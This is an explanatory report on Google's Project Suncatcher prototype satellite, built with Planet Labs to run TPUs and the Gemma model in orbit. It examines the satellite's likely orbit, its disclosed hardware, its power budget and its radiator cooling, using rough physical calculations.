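# Google's Project Suncatcher prototype satellite, built with Planet Labs: its design, tests and first results

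## What the satellite is and why Google built it

Project Suncatcher is a Google research program to find out whether AI computers could one day run in orbit on solar power. Its first satellite, a prototype the size of a refrigerator, was launched on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026. Google developed it with Planet Labs, a San Francisco company that photographs the Earth from its own satellites. The satellite carries four of the chips that Google uses for AI in its data centers. They run a version of Gemma, one of Google's language models, for 15 minutes at a time and then have to cool. Google hopes the mission will last a year, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The solar panels supply up to about 1,000 watts, roughly what a microwave oven draws. That figure comes from Rojas (2026), *Google tests AI chips in orbit with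 Project Suncatcher satellite*, which doesn't name a source for it, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

### Chips, models and orbits

The chips are Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, which Google designs for its own data centers. Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a TPU devotes most of its circuitry to that one job, while an ordinary processor has to handle many. Unlike those data centers, the prototype has no air or water to cool the chips, no atmosphere overhead to absorb most cosmic radiation, and no technicians on site.

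Such chips can be used to train an AI model or to run it. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and for a large model it can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, and a handful of chips can manage it. The prototype does inference, and NPR reports that Gemma will answer simple queries. Gemma is an open-weight model, which means Google publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them.

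A satellite consists of a payload, which does the satellite's main job, and a bus, which holds the payload, powers it, points it and provides radio contact with the ground. On this satellite, the TPUs are the payload and Planet provides the bus.

The case for computing in space depends on the orbit. Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. At 650 kilometers, the height Google assumes in its studies of a larger system, a satellite circles the planet in about 98 minutes. In an unfavorable orbit, it spends more than half an hour of each lap in the Earth's shadow, where anything on board that needs power has to run on a battery.

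A sun-synchronous orbit keeps a nearly fixed angle to the Sun. The gravitational pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly rotates the plane of a tilted orbit. With the right combination of tilt and height, the plane turns just under one degree a day, or once a year, matching the Earth's movement around the Sun. The satellite then passes over any given place at about the same local solar time on each visit. This is useful for imaging satellites because shadows fall the same way from one picture to the next.

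A sun-synchronous orbit doesn't guarantee constant sunlight. A satellite in one that crosses the equator at 10:30 a.m. local time can still pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the crossings fall near 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., so the satellite travels above the line between day and night with the Sun always off to one side. Even then, at a height like 650 kilometers, the tilt of Earth's axis causes short eclipses for part of the year, so the satellite is almost always in sunlight, but not constantly.

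NPR reports that the prototype is in a sun-synchronous orbit and that its panels will almost never be in the shade, so it doesn't need heavy batteries. Such constant sunlight fits a dawn-dusk orbit but not a mid-morning one, and both can be sun-synchronous. NPR doesn't give the orbit's altitude or the local time at which the satellite crosses the equator. The satellite launched on Transporter-18, a rideshare mission that carried many customers' satellites on one rocket, and rideshare customers have less say over their orbit than a customer who buys the whole launch. We therefore can't tell how much sunlight the prototype gets just from knowing that its orbit is sun-synchronous.

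### Computing where the sunlight is

Google's researchers explained the reasoning behind the project in a November 2025 preprint, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). They start from the Sun's output of 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. They trace the idea of collecting some of this energy in space to Isaac Asimov's 1941 short story "Reason", and note that getting the power back to the ground has been a problem for such proposals ever since.

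Project Suncatcher would put computers next to solar panels in orbit, so that only questions and answers, not electricity, would have to travel between space and the ground. Inference suits this arrangement unusually well because a few hundred words of text take up only a few kilobytes, which a radio link can easily carry, however much computing went into producing them. According to the preprint, radio is sufficient for a pilot project, but a full-scale system would eventually need lasers to reach the ground.

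The advantage of moving to orbit is more sunlight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a panel in a suitable orbit receives up to 8 times as much solar energy in a year as a panel at mid-latitude on Earth. A rough calculation shows how such a figure can arise. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts, which comes to about 11,900 kilowatt-hours over a year without night or cloud. An eighth of that is about 1,490 kilowatt-hours, a plausible yearly total for a fixed panel of the same size in much of central Europe. In a sunny desert, the same panel would receive well over 2,000 kilowatt-hours, and the orbital advantage would shrink to around 5 times.

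The qualifiers "up to" and "mid-latitude" both matter, but the second is often omitted. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), the blog post that accompanied the preprint, compares the orbiting panel with one on Earth without specifying a latitude. Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) does the same when it relays the company's claim. The factor also covers only the energy that reaches a panel and excludes the cost of putting the panel in orbit.

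In their preprint, the researchers favor a dawn-dusk orbit because it provides near-continuous power, and a low one because higher orbits cost more to reach and add delay to every message. A dawn-dusk orbit lengthens the delay to some places on the ground, but the researchers accept this for the extra power. They estimate that low dawn-dusk orbits have room for terawatts of computing, billions of times the prototype's kilowatt.

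In the preprint, the researchers justify the project by pointing to growing demand for AI. They write that Google cut the energy used per Gemini query by a factor of 33 within a year, but use of AI products grew even faster. According to NPR, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that demand for AI services exceeded supply, and he expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for the year, more than six times the 2022 figure. Data centers on Earth also need land and often water, and they increasingly face local opposition.

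The preprint's argument depends on AI turning out to be a general-purpose technology on the order of electricity. In that case, demand for power would keep climbing, and the largest source of it, the Sun, would be worth considering. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that researchers have already proven much of the technology, but that the cost and complexity of upkeep grow tenfold or perhaps a hundredfold when no technician can reach a broken machine. Lucia thinks the payoff has to be correspondingly big.

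### How one satellite joined a plan for two

Google made the project public on 4 November 2025. Its next step, according to *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025), was a "learning mission" with Planet that would put two prototype satellites into orbit by early 2027. The single satellite was not part of that plan. Beals, who leads the project, wrote in that day's post that the mission would show how Google's models and TPUs operate in space and try out laser links between the satellites for sharing machine-learning work.

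Planet's announcement of the same mission described two spacecraft flying in tandem, built on the same bus as Owl, its new line of imaging satellites. De Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* also reported a research contract for two small demonstration satellites, built on the Owl platform with extended solar arrays, for launch in 2027. In ISS Tracker's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*, Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, also speaks of only two satellites.

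Google announced the third satellite, a prototype, on 24 September 2026, a week before its planned launch on 1 October (*Google's AI Satellite Prototype Launches on SpaceX October 1*, The News International, 2026). After the launch, NPR reported that Google still planned to orbit two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them.

Google split the learning mission. It used a single satellite, which could fly sooner, to test whether TPUs work in orbit, and left the laser link, which takes two spacecraft, to the linked pair. The dates do not suggest that the single satellite replaced a delayed pair. The pair was due by early 2027 from the start, and Google still plans to launch it in 2027, although "next year" is a looser promise than "by early 2027" and would cover a launch in December.

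Drawing on New York Times reporting, Maxwell (2026) writes in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* that Google sped up its timeline by putting its chips inside a ready-made Planet satellite. The article explains little about why Google wanted to fly early, but a likely motive was to collect data from orbit, which Google will use to refine its later designs, according to Xinhua's summary of the launch announcement.

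How much the results can shape the 2027 pair depends on when the pair launches. If it launches in the first months of the year, its builders will have had at most a few months of data, enough to learn whether the chips start up and how quickly they heat. Slow deterioration over the prototype's planned year would not be clear until the autumn of 2027. That would be too late to change hardware already in orbit, so those findings could only inform later satellites.

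### Who does what

Google supplies the TPUs, the model and the experiments. Its researchers also designed the heat pipes and radiators that cool the chips, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*. Planet provides and operates the spacecraft. SpaceX launched the satellite on a Falcon 9 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, and its role ended when the rocket released the satellite. NPR reports that Planet then gets the satellite up and running before Google switches on the TPUs and tests them.

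The partners have different stakes in the outcome. Marshall said Planet took the work because it was close to Owl and could lead to "a big program in the future". Planet is developing a bus it needs anyway, partly on a customer's contract, and could sell many more if the idea succeeds. SpaceX, by contrast, is carrying a competitor's experiment. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it has asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites of its own. SpaceX says it may begin deploying computing satellites in 2028.

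Accounts differ on which part of Google's corporate family the project belongs to. Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With 'Project Suncatcher' Moonshot* places it in X, the company's "moonshot factory". But Google announced the project on its Google Research blog, in a post Beals signed as senior director of a group named Paradigms of Intelligence, and the preprint gives every author's affiliation only as Google. The attribution to X may have come only from Google's description of Suncatcher as a moonshot.

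### "A very minimal test"

Beals told NPR that the prototype is "a very minimal test" to make sure the chips can run in space. In a company post quoted by NPR, Google describes the purpose more fully, citing the physical stress of spaceflight and the radiation and extreme temperatures that follow. A launch shakes hardware violently for about ten minutes. Radiation can flip bits in a working chip and wears it out over time. Chips are hard to cool in a vacuum because there is no air to carry the heat away, so Gemma runs in short bursts.

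Engineers can simulate each of these conditions on the ground, and Google did so before launch. The satellite exposes the same four chips to them, one after another and then together, in the environment where a larger system would have to work. Success would tell Google more than failure would. If the TPUs run, Google will know that its data-center chips can survive a launch and compute in orbit, at least in this spacecraft and for as long as they last. If they fail, the cause might be the chips, the cooling or the power supply, and nobody can bring the satellite back to find out.

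Some press reports call the satellite "MVP". Maxwell gives this as its name, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth*, uses "Project Suncatcher MVP". In the technology industry, the letters normally stand for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that its makers can still learn from, which fits Beals's description well. Google's launch announcement, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026), uses only the term "prototype satellite".

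By the time of that announcement, Google's team had contacted the satellite and found it operating as expected, Xinhua reported. This launch-day finding concerned the spacecraft; Google expected to gather data on the TPUs over the following weeks.

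## What Google and Planet have disclosed about the hardware

Google and Planet have described the prototype mostly in general terms, and many of the figures became public through news reports. Google's main account before the launch was *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026), a post published on 24 September 2026 that NPR and Rojas both used as a source. More details came out at the end of October, after the satellite had returned its first answer. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays them from TechCrunch, The Register and posts by Google staff.

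Rojas repeats NPR's sentences on the chips, the sunlight and the batteries almost word for word, so his report does not independently confirm those points. The table lists each part with its most direct source.

| Part | Description | Source and date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs | Four; only one runs at a time | NPR, 1 Oct 2026; Stanciuc, 1 Nov 2026 | Generation |
| Host computer | An AMD server in ground tests | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, Nov 2025 | Type on the satellite |
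| Solar panels | Up to about 1,000 watts | Rojas, 29 Oct 2026; Stanciuc, 1 Nov 2026 | Area, type of cell |
| Battery | Accounts conflict | NPR, 1 Oct 2026; Stanciuc, 1 Nov 2026 | Capacity, mass |
| Cooling | Heat pipes and radiators | NPR, 1 Oct 2026 | Area, temperature, mass |
| Radio | Contact through ground stations | Stanciuc, 1 Nov 2026 | Frequencies, data rate |
| Bus | Owl, but announced only for the 2027 pair | Planet, Nov 2025 | Bus of the prototype |
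| Size | "Refrigerator-sized" | NPR, 1 Oct 2026 | Dimensions |
| Mass | No figure | None | Mass |
| Orbit | Sun-synchronous | NPR, 1 Oct 2026 | Altitude, exact plane |

### The TPUs and their host computer

Google has made several generations of TPU, and it is unconfirmed which one is on the satellite. Beals (2026) refers only to a "data center class TPU" in the summary of the 30 October post *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. That wording rules out the Edge TPU, a small low-power chip that Google designed for devices such as cameras and sensors. NPR adds that Google has already deployed the chips in its data centers, which is true of more than one generation.

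The prototype's TPU is most likely Trillium, the sixth generation, also called v6e. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Trillium in a proton beam to simulate the radiation in a sun-synchronous orbit, and they describe their results as the first published for a device of this kind. To fly a different TPU, Google would have had to repeat those tests or launch without them. Citing the September post, Rojas reports that Google tested chips in a proton beam while they ran AI workloads. This matches the Trillium tests, but Rojas doesn't name the generation either.

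Which TPU the satellite carries affects how far the ground tests apply. According to the preprint, a chip's sensitivity to radiation depends partly on its manufacturing process and circuit designs. If the satellite carries Trillium, Google can compare errors in orbit directly with those from the beam tests. If it carries a newer TPU, any difference could come from either the chip or the environment.

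The satellite carries four TPUs, but its limited power supply allows only one to run at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to Stanciuc's account of a TechCrunch report. The other three give Google more chips to compare, and the mission could continue if one failed.

A TPU also needs a host, an ordinary computer that loads the model, sends inputs to the chip and collects the results. In the radiation tests, the host was the AMD server that normally accompanies a Trillium. It is unclear whether Google flew a version of that server or a smaller computer. The choice affects the power budget, because the host has to run whenever a TPU does, and reliability, because a host crash interrupts the model even if the TPU is working. The bus normally carries its own flight computer, separate from the host.

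### Panels, radiators and radio

Rojas reports that the solar panels produce up to 1 kilowatt. According to Stanciuc, TechCrunch gives the same figure in an article for which it spoke to a Google spokesperson. The second report makes the figure somewhat more certain, though neither Rojas nor Stanciuc attributes it to a named person. "Up to" presumably means the output when the panels face the Sun, and the average over an orbit will be lower if the satellite passes through shadow.

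The satellite's power gives a rough idea of the size of its solar panels. Good solar cells for spacecraft turn about 30 percent of sunlight into electricity, or some 400 watts per square meter above the atmosphere. Generating a kilowatt takes about 2.5 square meters of these cells, or closer to 4 if Planet used cheaper silicon ones. The door of a tall refrigerator is just over 1 square meter, so the panels almost certainly unfold after launch, and "refrigerator-sized" probably describes the satellite's body or its folded state.

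The cooling system uses a heat pipe to carry heat from the chip to a radiator, which emits it into space as infrared light. The pipe is a sealed tube containing a little fluid, which evaporates next to the chip and condenses at the cold end, releasing the heat there. A porous lining draws the liquid back, so the pipe needs no pump and works without gravity. The preprint proposed the same arrangement for a full-scale system, with the chips at their normal operating temperatures.

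Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components on the satellite and that the team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips. This is the closest Google has come to giving a mass for any part. The radiators' weight constrains the design because every extra kilogram adds to the launch cost. Beals's description doesn't include their size or operating temperature, which largely determine how much heat the satellite can shed.

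Stanciuc reports that Google sent its first question to the satellite during a pass over a ground station, and that the answer arrived as the satellite flew over Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. A satellite in a near-polar orbit passes close to the pole each time it circles the Earth, so a station on Svalbard can contact it far more often than one near the equator. The radio's frequencies and data rate remain unknown.

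### An Owl, a Pelican or something else

The bus that Planet named, Owl, was for the 2027 pair of satellites, not the prototype. The extended solar arrays that de Selding reported were also for that pair.

Two details suggest that the prototype differs from the 2027 pair. Maxwell describes it as a ready-made Planet satellite, whereas Owl was still in development when Planet announced the partnership. TechCrunch also reported, citing Stanciuc, that the 2027 satellites will generate more power than the prototype, a difference that would need another explanation if the prototype already had the Owl bus and the extended arrays. These details don't rule out Owl, because Planet could have used an early version with smaller panels.

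One candidate among Planet's existing designs is Pelican, a line of high-resolution imaging satellites. On 20 July 2026, about ten weeks before the launch, Planet asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radios of American satellites, to change its Pelican license. The change would let Planet deploy a single "Pelican V1" satellite at an altitude of up to 610 kilometers, according to the FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). The timing and the request for a single satellite could fit the prototype.

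However, the request doesn't mention Google, Suncatcher or Transporter-18. Planet also flies Pelicans for its own imaging business and could have wanted to launch one of those on another rocket. Planet Labs' press release of 31 August, *Planet Ships Tanager-2 and 18 SuperDoves to Launch Site* (2026), lists 19 of the company's satellites for Transporter-18, none of them a Pelican. The list also omits the prototype, but Google didn't announce the prototype until more than three weeks later.

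This evidence doesn't identify the prototype's bus or establish that the prototype flies at 610 kilometers. The Pelican may be missing because the satellite in the FCC request was the prototype under another name, but its absence is equally consistent with an ordinary Pelican that flew elsewhere or had not yet shipped.

The prototype's mass is not well known either. Next Spaceflight, a website that tracks launches, describes Transporter-18 as a flight for "ESPA class" payloads, named after a ring-shaped adapter that holds small satellites on a rocket. Such satellites typically weigh up to a few hundred kilograms, which sets a loose upper limit. The site also lists a starting price of $350,000 for up to 50 kilograms of payload, but customers can pay for more, so this allowance doesn't indicate the prototype's mass.

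### A mid-morning orbit

The launch suggests that the prototype is not in a dawn-dusk orbit, which it would need for the near-constant sunlight that NPR describes. SpaceX has a separate rideshare flight for dawn-dusk orbits, called Twilight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Fire detectors, military tech demos, 3D printers among SpaceX rideshare payloads* (2026). The prototype flew on Transporter, SpaceX's more general rideshare service to sun-synchronous orbits.

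The time of day at launch gives a more direct clue. A rocket that flies straight into orbit leaves its satellites in a plane that passes close to the launch site at liftoff, so the local solar time there nearly fixes the plane's angle to the Sun. According to Next Spaceflight, the rocket lifted off at 18:32 Greenwich time and headed south. SpaceX's account, reposted in *Start von SpaceX Falcon9 mit Transporter-18 Mission* (2026), gives the matching local clock time of 11:32 a.m.

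Based on its launch time and site, the satellite should cross the equator southbound a little after 10 a.m. local solar time and northbound a little after 10 p.m., roughly four hours away from a dawn-dusk orbit. Vandenberg lies at about 120.6 degrees west. At four minutes per degree, solar time there is about 8 hours and 2 minutes behind Greenwich, which puts liftoff at 10:30 a.m. solar time. A sun-synchronous orbit tilts slightly against the Earth's rotation, so a southbound rocket also moves a little west, and local solar time is about 20 minutes earlier when it reaches the equator.

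In such a plane, at altitudes between about 525 and 650 kilometers, the satellite spends about 34 minutes of each 95- to 98-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. That time barely changes with altitude within this range, because a higher satellite takes longer to complete an orbit but spends a smaller share of it in shadow. Panels that produce 1,000 watts in full sunlight would average around 650 watts over the whole orbit, even if they faced the Sun directly whenever the satellite was in sunlight.

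Moving the satellite to a dawn-dusk orbit after launch would have been impractical. Turning the plane of an orbit by 60 degrees takes a change in velocity equal to the orbital speed, about 7.5 kilometers per second, which is far more than a small satellite can manage. A slower method is to change altitude so that the Earth's bulge rotates the plane at a slightly different rate. With a change of 100 kilometers, this would take more than three years, and the mission is supposed to last one.

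According to SpaceX, four transfer vehicles on the same rocket carried 41 of its 130 payloads for later release. The prototype was almost certainly not among those payloads, since Google had already contacted it by the time the company announced the launch that day. In any case, such a vehicle would face the same difficulty in changing its orbital plane.

This estimate is calculated from the launch, and a tracked orbit would be better evidence. The US Space Force publishes orbital data for most of the objects it tracks, and an entry identified as the prototype would show both its altitude and its orbital plane. Until then, a mid-morning orbit is much more likely than the one NPR's description implies. The reporter may have applied a feature of Google's planned constellation to the first satellite, but the error could equally have come from a conversation with the company.

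### Whether the satellite needs a battery

Accounts of the satellite's battery conflict. NPR reports that the near-constant sunlight in its orbit removes the need for "heavy batteries or backup power". But according to Stanciuc, Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, wrote on X that the model ran on stored solar energy. Satellites normally store energy in batteries.

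Neither statement is strong evidence by itself. NPR's is a reporter's paraphrase without a named source. Sanseviero works on the model and may have been describing the power supply loosely in a short post. But if the satellite spends about a third of its time in darkness, Sanseviero's version is more plausible, because the radio, flight computer and heaters need electricity at night whether or not a TPU is running. Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits also carry batteries, for the period before their panels unfold, for seasonal eclipses and for faults that leave the panels pointing away from the Sun.

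Both statements can be partly right, because the battery need not be heavy. If the satellite drew its full kilowatt from the battery for 20 minutes, it would use about 330 watt-hours. Operators usually discharge a satellite's battery only partway, so that it survives thousands of cycles. If they used 30 percent of its capacity, the battery would have to hold about 1,100 watt-hours. At 150 watt-hours per kilogram, which is typical of lithium-ion packs, it would weigh around 7 kilograms, a modest share of the mass of a satellite weighing a hundred kilograms or more.

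A satellite that computed continuously would need about 570 watt-hours from its batteries for every kilowatt of load to get through each 34-minute night, more than 5,000 times a year. A dawn-dusk orbit would therefore save a full-scale system a good deal of battery mass. The prototype works in short bursts and can recharge between them, so Google gave up little by accepting a different orbit.

### What the builders' statements can establish

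Google and Planet are the best available sources on what hardware the satellite carries. Google knows how many TPUs it installed and how it cools them, and it has little to gain from misstating either. The companies' statements are weaker evidence of how well the hardware works. Beals's remark about heavy radiators is somewhat credible because it admits a drawback, but a description of the cooling system can't show that it keeps the chips at a safe temperature.

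Most of the undisclosed details are ones an outsider would need to check the design. Without the radiator's area and temperature, nobody outside the project can work out how long a TPU can safely run. The battery's capacity would show whether Google can use the chips at night. The satellite's mass matters most for the larger plan, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues aim to get as much computing as possible from each kilogram launched. They compare existing satellites by mass per kilowatt of solar power, but outsiders can't calculate that ratio for the prototype because only its solar power is public, not its mass.

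Planet's license filings may eventually fill some of these gaps. An American operator normally has to tell the FCC which frequencies and orbit a satellite will use and how it will avoid leaving debris, and the debris analysis often includes the satellite's mass and dimensions. The filings probably wouldn't identify the TPU or give the temperature of the radiators, which only Google and Planet can publish.

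## Power and heat: what can be calculated from 1,000 watts

The prototype can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, for 15 to 20 minutes, depending on the report. On launch day, NPR reported a limit of 15 minutes and attributed it to heat. Four weeks later, TechCrunch reported about 20 minutes and attributed the limit to electricity, writing that "the power demands of the TPU mean it can only turn one on" for that long. The passage appears in Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026). Stanciuc repeats TechCrunch's explanation.

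Other reports don't settle the matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites NPR for the 15-minute figure. A Chinese article, 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), reports one TPU running for about 20 minutes, as TechCrunch does, but gives heat as the reason. It cites no source for that reason and may have combined the two accounts.

NPR reported its duration before Google had switched on the chips in orbit, and TechCrunch reported its own after about three weeks of checks. Google may have lengthened the runs once it had temperature readings, or the two outlets may have rounded differently.

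The two explanations also overlap, because nearly every watt a chip draws turns into heat. But a satellite can run short of electricity without overheating, and vice versa. Rough calculations can show which problem is more likely here, and whether the same cause explains both the length of a run and the restriction to one TPU.

### What the panels can supply

The earlier estimate of about 2.5 square meters of panel left out the gaps between the solar cells. If the cells are 30 percent efficient and cover 90 percent of the panel, each square meter turns 1,361 watts of sunlight into about 367 watts of electricity, so the prototype needs about 2.7 square meters to produce 1,000 watts.

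Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used this method to estimate the power of SpaceX's Starlink V2 mini, a communications satellite with about 105 square meters of panels. They assumed the same coverage but an efficiency of 22 percent, and got about 28 kilowatts. The prototype would need 3.7 square meters of panels at that efficiency.

These areas assume that the panels face the Sun squarely. A panel tilted 60 degrees away produces half as much power. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports on computers the team operated on two small Chinese satellites, notes that pointing a camera or an antenna can turn the panels away from the Sun or put them in the satellite's own shadow. The average could therefore be well below 1,000 watts even in sunlight.

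The launch time implies a mid-morning orbit, which would give the satellite about 62 minutes of sunlight in each 96-minute orbit. At full output, the panels would collect about 1,030 watt-hours in that time.

### A power budget for one TPU

Published estimates of the TPU's power vary widely. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that covers the energy use of AI services, lists 350 watts for a Trillium, the TPU most likely to be on board, and 230 watts for the older v5e. These figures are thermal design powers, the heat a cooling system must be able to remove when the chip is under heavy load.

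SemiAnalysis' *tpuv5e the new benchmark in cost* puts the power consumption of the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centers, at about five times the v5e's. The H100's thermal design power is 700 watts, so the v5e would draw about 140 watts instead of 230. If the figure for Trillium is too high by the same proportion, a Trillium draws about 210 watts.

The budget below uses 350 watts, which is probably somewhat high for this mission. A chip that answers one short question at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it rarely reaches its maximum power.

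| Load | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One TPU | 350 W | *Token Arena*, for a Trillium at full load |
| Host computer | 150 W | Assumption: one server processor, lightly loaded, with memory and storage |
| Satellite bus | 150 W | Assumption: flight computer, pointing, radio and heaters |
| Conversion losses | 65 W | Assumption: 10 percent of the other loads |
| Total | 715 W | |

On these assumptions, the panels can run one TPU in full sunlight with 285 watts to spare. A second TPU would bring the total to 1,100 watts, 100 watts over the limit, and all four would need 1,870 watts. This supports the part of TechCrunch's explanation that concerns the number of chips.

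That result depends heavily on the chip's power. At 210 watts per TPU, running two together would take only about 790 watts, which is within the limit. Even at 350 watts, a battery could cover the 100-watt shortfall for 20 minutes with 33 watt-hours, about what a small laptop battery holds. The converters that feed the TPUs could set a firmer limit if Planet or Google sized them for one chip. Google may also have had no reason to run two, since one chip is enough for simple queries.

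### Electricity for longer runs

Limited electricity is a much weaker explanation for why a run ends after 20 minutes. Including its share of the losses, the bus needs 165 watts continuously, or about 265 watt-hours per 96-minute orbit. That leaves about 770 watt-hours for computing. The TPU and its host together need 550 watts, including losses, so they could run for about 84 minutes per orbit. Battery losses would shorten this somewhat. NPR describes the prototype's orbit as almost constantly sunlit, which would provide enough power to run one TPU without a break.

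Energy would limit the satellite to one 20-minute run per orbit only if its panels averaged about 430 watts in sunlight, less than half their stated maximum. This could happen if the panels are fixed to the satellite's body and the satellite often points them away from the Sun.

A small battery could have the same effect if Google runs the model at night. The whole satellite would then draw 715 watts from the battery, or about 240 watt-hours in 20 minutes. A 1,100-watt-hour battery discharged by 30 percent could supply that and power the bus for the rest of the night. A battery half that size, discharged by the same percentage, would last only about 14 minutes at 715 watts. Sanseviero, the Gemma engineer, said the model ran on stored solar energy, so night runs are conceivable, but Google could avoid this limit by running the TPU in daylight.

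Li and colleagues measured how heavy computing affects the battery of BUPT-1, a satellite with a volume of roughly 12 liters. The battery's average depth of discharge was normally about 16 percent, but several days of continuous computing raised it to about 35 percent, above the design limit of 30 percent. They estimate that raising the average from 25 to 30 percent shortens the battery's life by about a quarter. Google's prototype has to last only a year, so Google can accept more battery wear than the operator of a satellite built to last five years.

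### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

In orbit, heat can spread through the solid parts of a satellite, but there is no air or water outside to carry it away. Apart from the small amount of power sent out as radio signals, all the energy from the electricity the satellite uses eventually has to leave as infrared light. According to NPR, Google called cooling the chips "a crucial research challenge" in its September post.

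The prototype's heat pipes can move a lot of heat with little fluid because evaporation absorbs so much energy. Google hasn't named the fluid, but if it were water, each gram would absorb about 2,400 joules as it evaporated, so evaporating 0.15 grams a second would carry away the 350 watts from a TPU. A pumped loop in which the water warmed by 10 degrees would have to move over 8 grams a second to remove the same heat.

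*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, a 2025 design study, instead proposes pumping water through thin aluminum tubes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer passive methods, such as heat pipes, because they are more reliable. But if the chip boils off liquid faster than a heat pipe's porous lining can return it, the hot end dries out and its temperature climbs quickly.

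Heat pipes only move the heat, and the radiator has to get rid of it. The power that a surface radiates follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which are the same size as Celsius degrees but are counted from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature. At 300 K, or 27 °C, a square meter of surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 410 watts from one side.

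The Stefan–Boltzmann law reproduces a published estimate for a larger system. *AsterMind V1* (2026), a paper on computing in orbit, cites an estimate that a radiator of about 4 square meters emits 4 kilowatts at 45 °C, with an emissivity of 0.86 and both faces turned to deep space. The law gives 500 watts per square meter for each face, or 4 kilowatts in all.

Applying it to a real satellite from the outside is harder. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) assumes that a Starlink V2 mini has to shed 40 kilowatts at 370 K, and calculates that it needs about 19 square meters of two-sided radiator. In images of the satellite, the radiators appear to be two to three times smaller. The paper suggests that the solar cells may be less efficient than the 30 percent it assumed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated 28 kilowatts for the same satellite, which would cut the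 required area to about 13 square meters, still more than the images suggest. Estimates of the prototype's cooling could easily be off by a similar factor.

### How much radiator a TPU needs

A radiator in low orbit also absorbs heat from the Earth's infrared light, from sunlight the Earth reflects, and from any direct sunlight that hits it. White paint that absorbs a fifth of the sunlight falling on it takes in about 270 watts per square meter when it faces the Sun, so engineers try to keep radiators edge-on to the Sun or in shade.

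*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allows for these effects in a design for a much larger system. It subtracts 150 watts per square meter for absorbed heat and reduces the emitted power by 15 percent because the radiator's view of space is partly blocked. With the same allowances, the square meter at 300 K sheds about 200 watts, half the ideal figure.

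The table applies this method to the 550 watts from the TPU and its host. The last column averages the heat from one 20-minute run over a 96-minute orbit, which gives about 115 watts. These areas don't account for heat from the satellite's bus, which it also has to shed.

| Radiator temperature | Net heat shed per m² | Area for continuous running | Area for one 20-minute run per orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
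| 300 K (27 °C) | 200 W | 2.7 m² | 0.6 m² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 305 W | 1.8 m² | 0.4 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 500 W | 1.1 m² | 0.2 m² |

A hotter radiator can be much smaller, but the chip's temperature limit restricts how hot the radiator can get. As *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) explains, heat flows from the chip to the radiator only if the chip is hotter, and each layer of material between them adds to the temperature difference. Suppose the chip can safely reach 85 °C and the temperature difference between chip and radiator is 0.1 °C for every watt. At 350 watts, the radiator would be 35 °C cooler than the chip, or 50 °C. If the thermal resistance were twice as high, the radiator could reach only 15 °C and would need about twice the area. Good contact between the chip and the heat pipe can therefore greatly reduce the radiator area needed.

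Running the TPU and host continuously looks possible on a satellite of this size, but the radiator would take up much of the surface. At 320 K, it would need an area of 1.8 square meters, more than one side of a refrigerator. It would have to share the surface with antennas, sensors and the attachment to the rocket, unless Planet added panels that unfold. If Google ran the chips for only one short period per orbit, the radiator could be about a fifth of that size.

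### Storing heat during a short run

A satellite can run a TPU for a while with an undersized radiator because its mass absorbs the extra heat. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the warming rate as the surplus heat, in watts, divided by the product of the satellite's mass and its specific heat (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree).

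Suppose the TPU and host produce 500 watts more heat than the radiator can shed. Over 20 minutes, the surplus adds up to 600 kilojoules. Aluminum has a specific heat of about 900 joules per kilogram per degree, so this heat would warm 20 kilograms of it by about 33 degrees. After 15 minutes, the rise would be 25 degrees. In this example, the difference between NPR's figure and TechCrunch's changes the temperature by only about 8 degrees. Google could make up for that by starting with a cooler satellite or accepting a slightly hotter chip.

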